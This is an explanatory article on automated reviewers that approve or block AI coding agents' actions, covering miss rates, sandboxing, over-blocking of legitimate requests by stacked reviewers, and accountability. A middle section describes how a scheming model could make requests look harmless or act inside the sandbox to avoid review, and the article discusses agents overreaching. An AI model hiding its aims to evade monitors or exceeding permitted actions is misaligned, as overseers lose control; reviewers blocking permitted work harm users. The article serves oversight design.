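The programmer and writer Simon Willison objected to auto mode in March because protections that rely on AI are "non-deterministic by nature", meaning nobody can be sure they will be right every time. He preferred a sandbox that enforces fixed limits on files and network connections. In August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

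Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in a year, and an automated reviewer has an 11% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. A person who catches 13.6% would almost certainly let at least one through, and would miss between eight and nine on average. The automated reviewer is far better, but the company still needs backups.

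A sandbox can reliably stop an agent from reaching a folder or website, but it can't determine whether the agent should delete a particular file in a folder it's allowed to use. Sandboxing and automated review therefore complement each other. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company combines them for its own staff. Codex has to stay in its sandbox and can connect only to expected websites, and Auto-review handles requests for exceptions.

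### When the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake

An agent and its reviewer may be similar models from the same company, so whatever misleads one could mislead the other. Both companies try to reduce this risk by giving the reviewer a separate job, so that it isn't under the agent's pressure to finish the task. Anthropic also gives the reviewer different information. When it let the reviewer read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the reviewer became worse at catching overreach.

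This separation offers less protection if a model is deliberately hiding its aims, which researchers call scheming. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could make its requests look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check it. To catch scheming, they recommend other kinds of monitoring, including checks on the agent's reasoning.

A company could add a second reviewer based on a different model, but that can block a lot of legitimate work. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested models on 1,215 access requests, of which 767 were permitted. The best model wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Requiring a second reviewer to approve each request as well removed the one wrong approval but blocked another 171 permitted requests, 22% of the 767. These models were applying written access rules, not judging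 a programming agent, and another pair might have done better.

Jing and colleagues also found that a malfunctioning reviewer can look strict. When one model used a particular answer format, it gave no usable decision in about three-quarters of 160 cases, and the system blocked all of those actions. Judged only by the number of actions blocked, this reviewer would have looked very safe. Buyers should therefore ask how many legitimate actions a reviewer allows as well as how many harmful ones it blocks.

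### Who decides what the reviewer allows

Edwards and colleagues warned that an automatic decision reflects the values of whoever set it up. In auto mode, Anthropic makes most of the initial choices. It supplies more than twenty rules about what to block and decides how cautious the reviewer should be.

On its own, the quick stage of Anthropic's two-stage check would have missed only 6.6% of the real overreach, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower stage reduced those false alarms to 0.4% and raised the misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is overreach, then in 10,000 actions the quick stage alone would catch about one more case of overreach than both stages together and block about 800 more harmless actions. Most programmers would probably prefer to use both stages, as Anthropic does, because each false alarm makes the agent try again. A hospital whose agent can alter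 patient records might accept more false alarms to catch more overreach.

Customers can change some of these choices by specifying which websites and storage auto mode should trust, adding rules, and naming actions it must never approve. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the engineer in charge of the platform set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and lets companies and individuals adapt it, but a company's requirements take precedence over an employee's preferences. This lets an employer protect its data, but the clerk may be working under a policy she has never read and cannot change.

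### Who answers for an approved action

When the clerk presses "allow", it is at least clear who approved the deletion, even if she did not read the prompt. If an automated reviewer approves it, perhaps nobody at her company will know about it until someone needs the contract. Kunsman, the engineer at Gusto, says "you're still responsible for what happens". That is reasonable for an engineer who understands the risks and can turn auto mode off, but less fair to a clerk whose employer chose the setting for her.

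The clerk is still responsible for what she asked the agent to do and for any access she chose to give it. Her employer deserves most of the blame if it let an agent delete its only copies of contracts. If the reviewer approved something that its maker had promised it would block, the maker deserves a share. Who has to pay for the loss is a separate question that depends on the law and on the agreements between the parties.

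Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. A person who has to approve only a few important actions, and knows why they are important, is more likely to judge them well than the testers were. The clerk could leave routine file operations to the reviewer and set a standing rule that the agent must ask her before it pays anyone.
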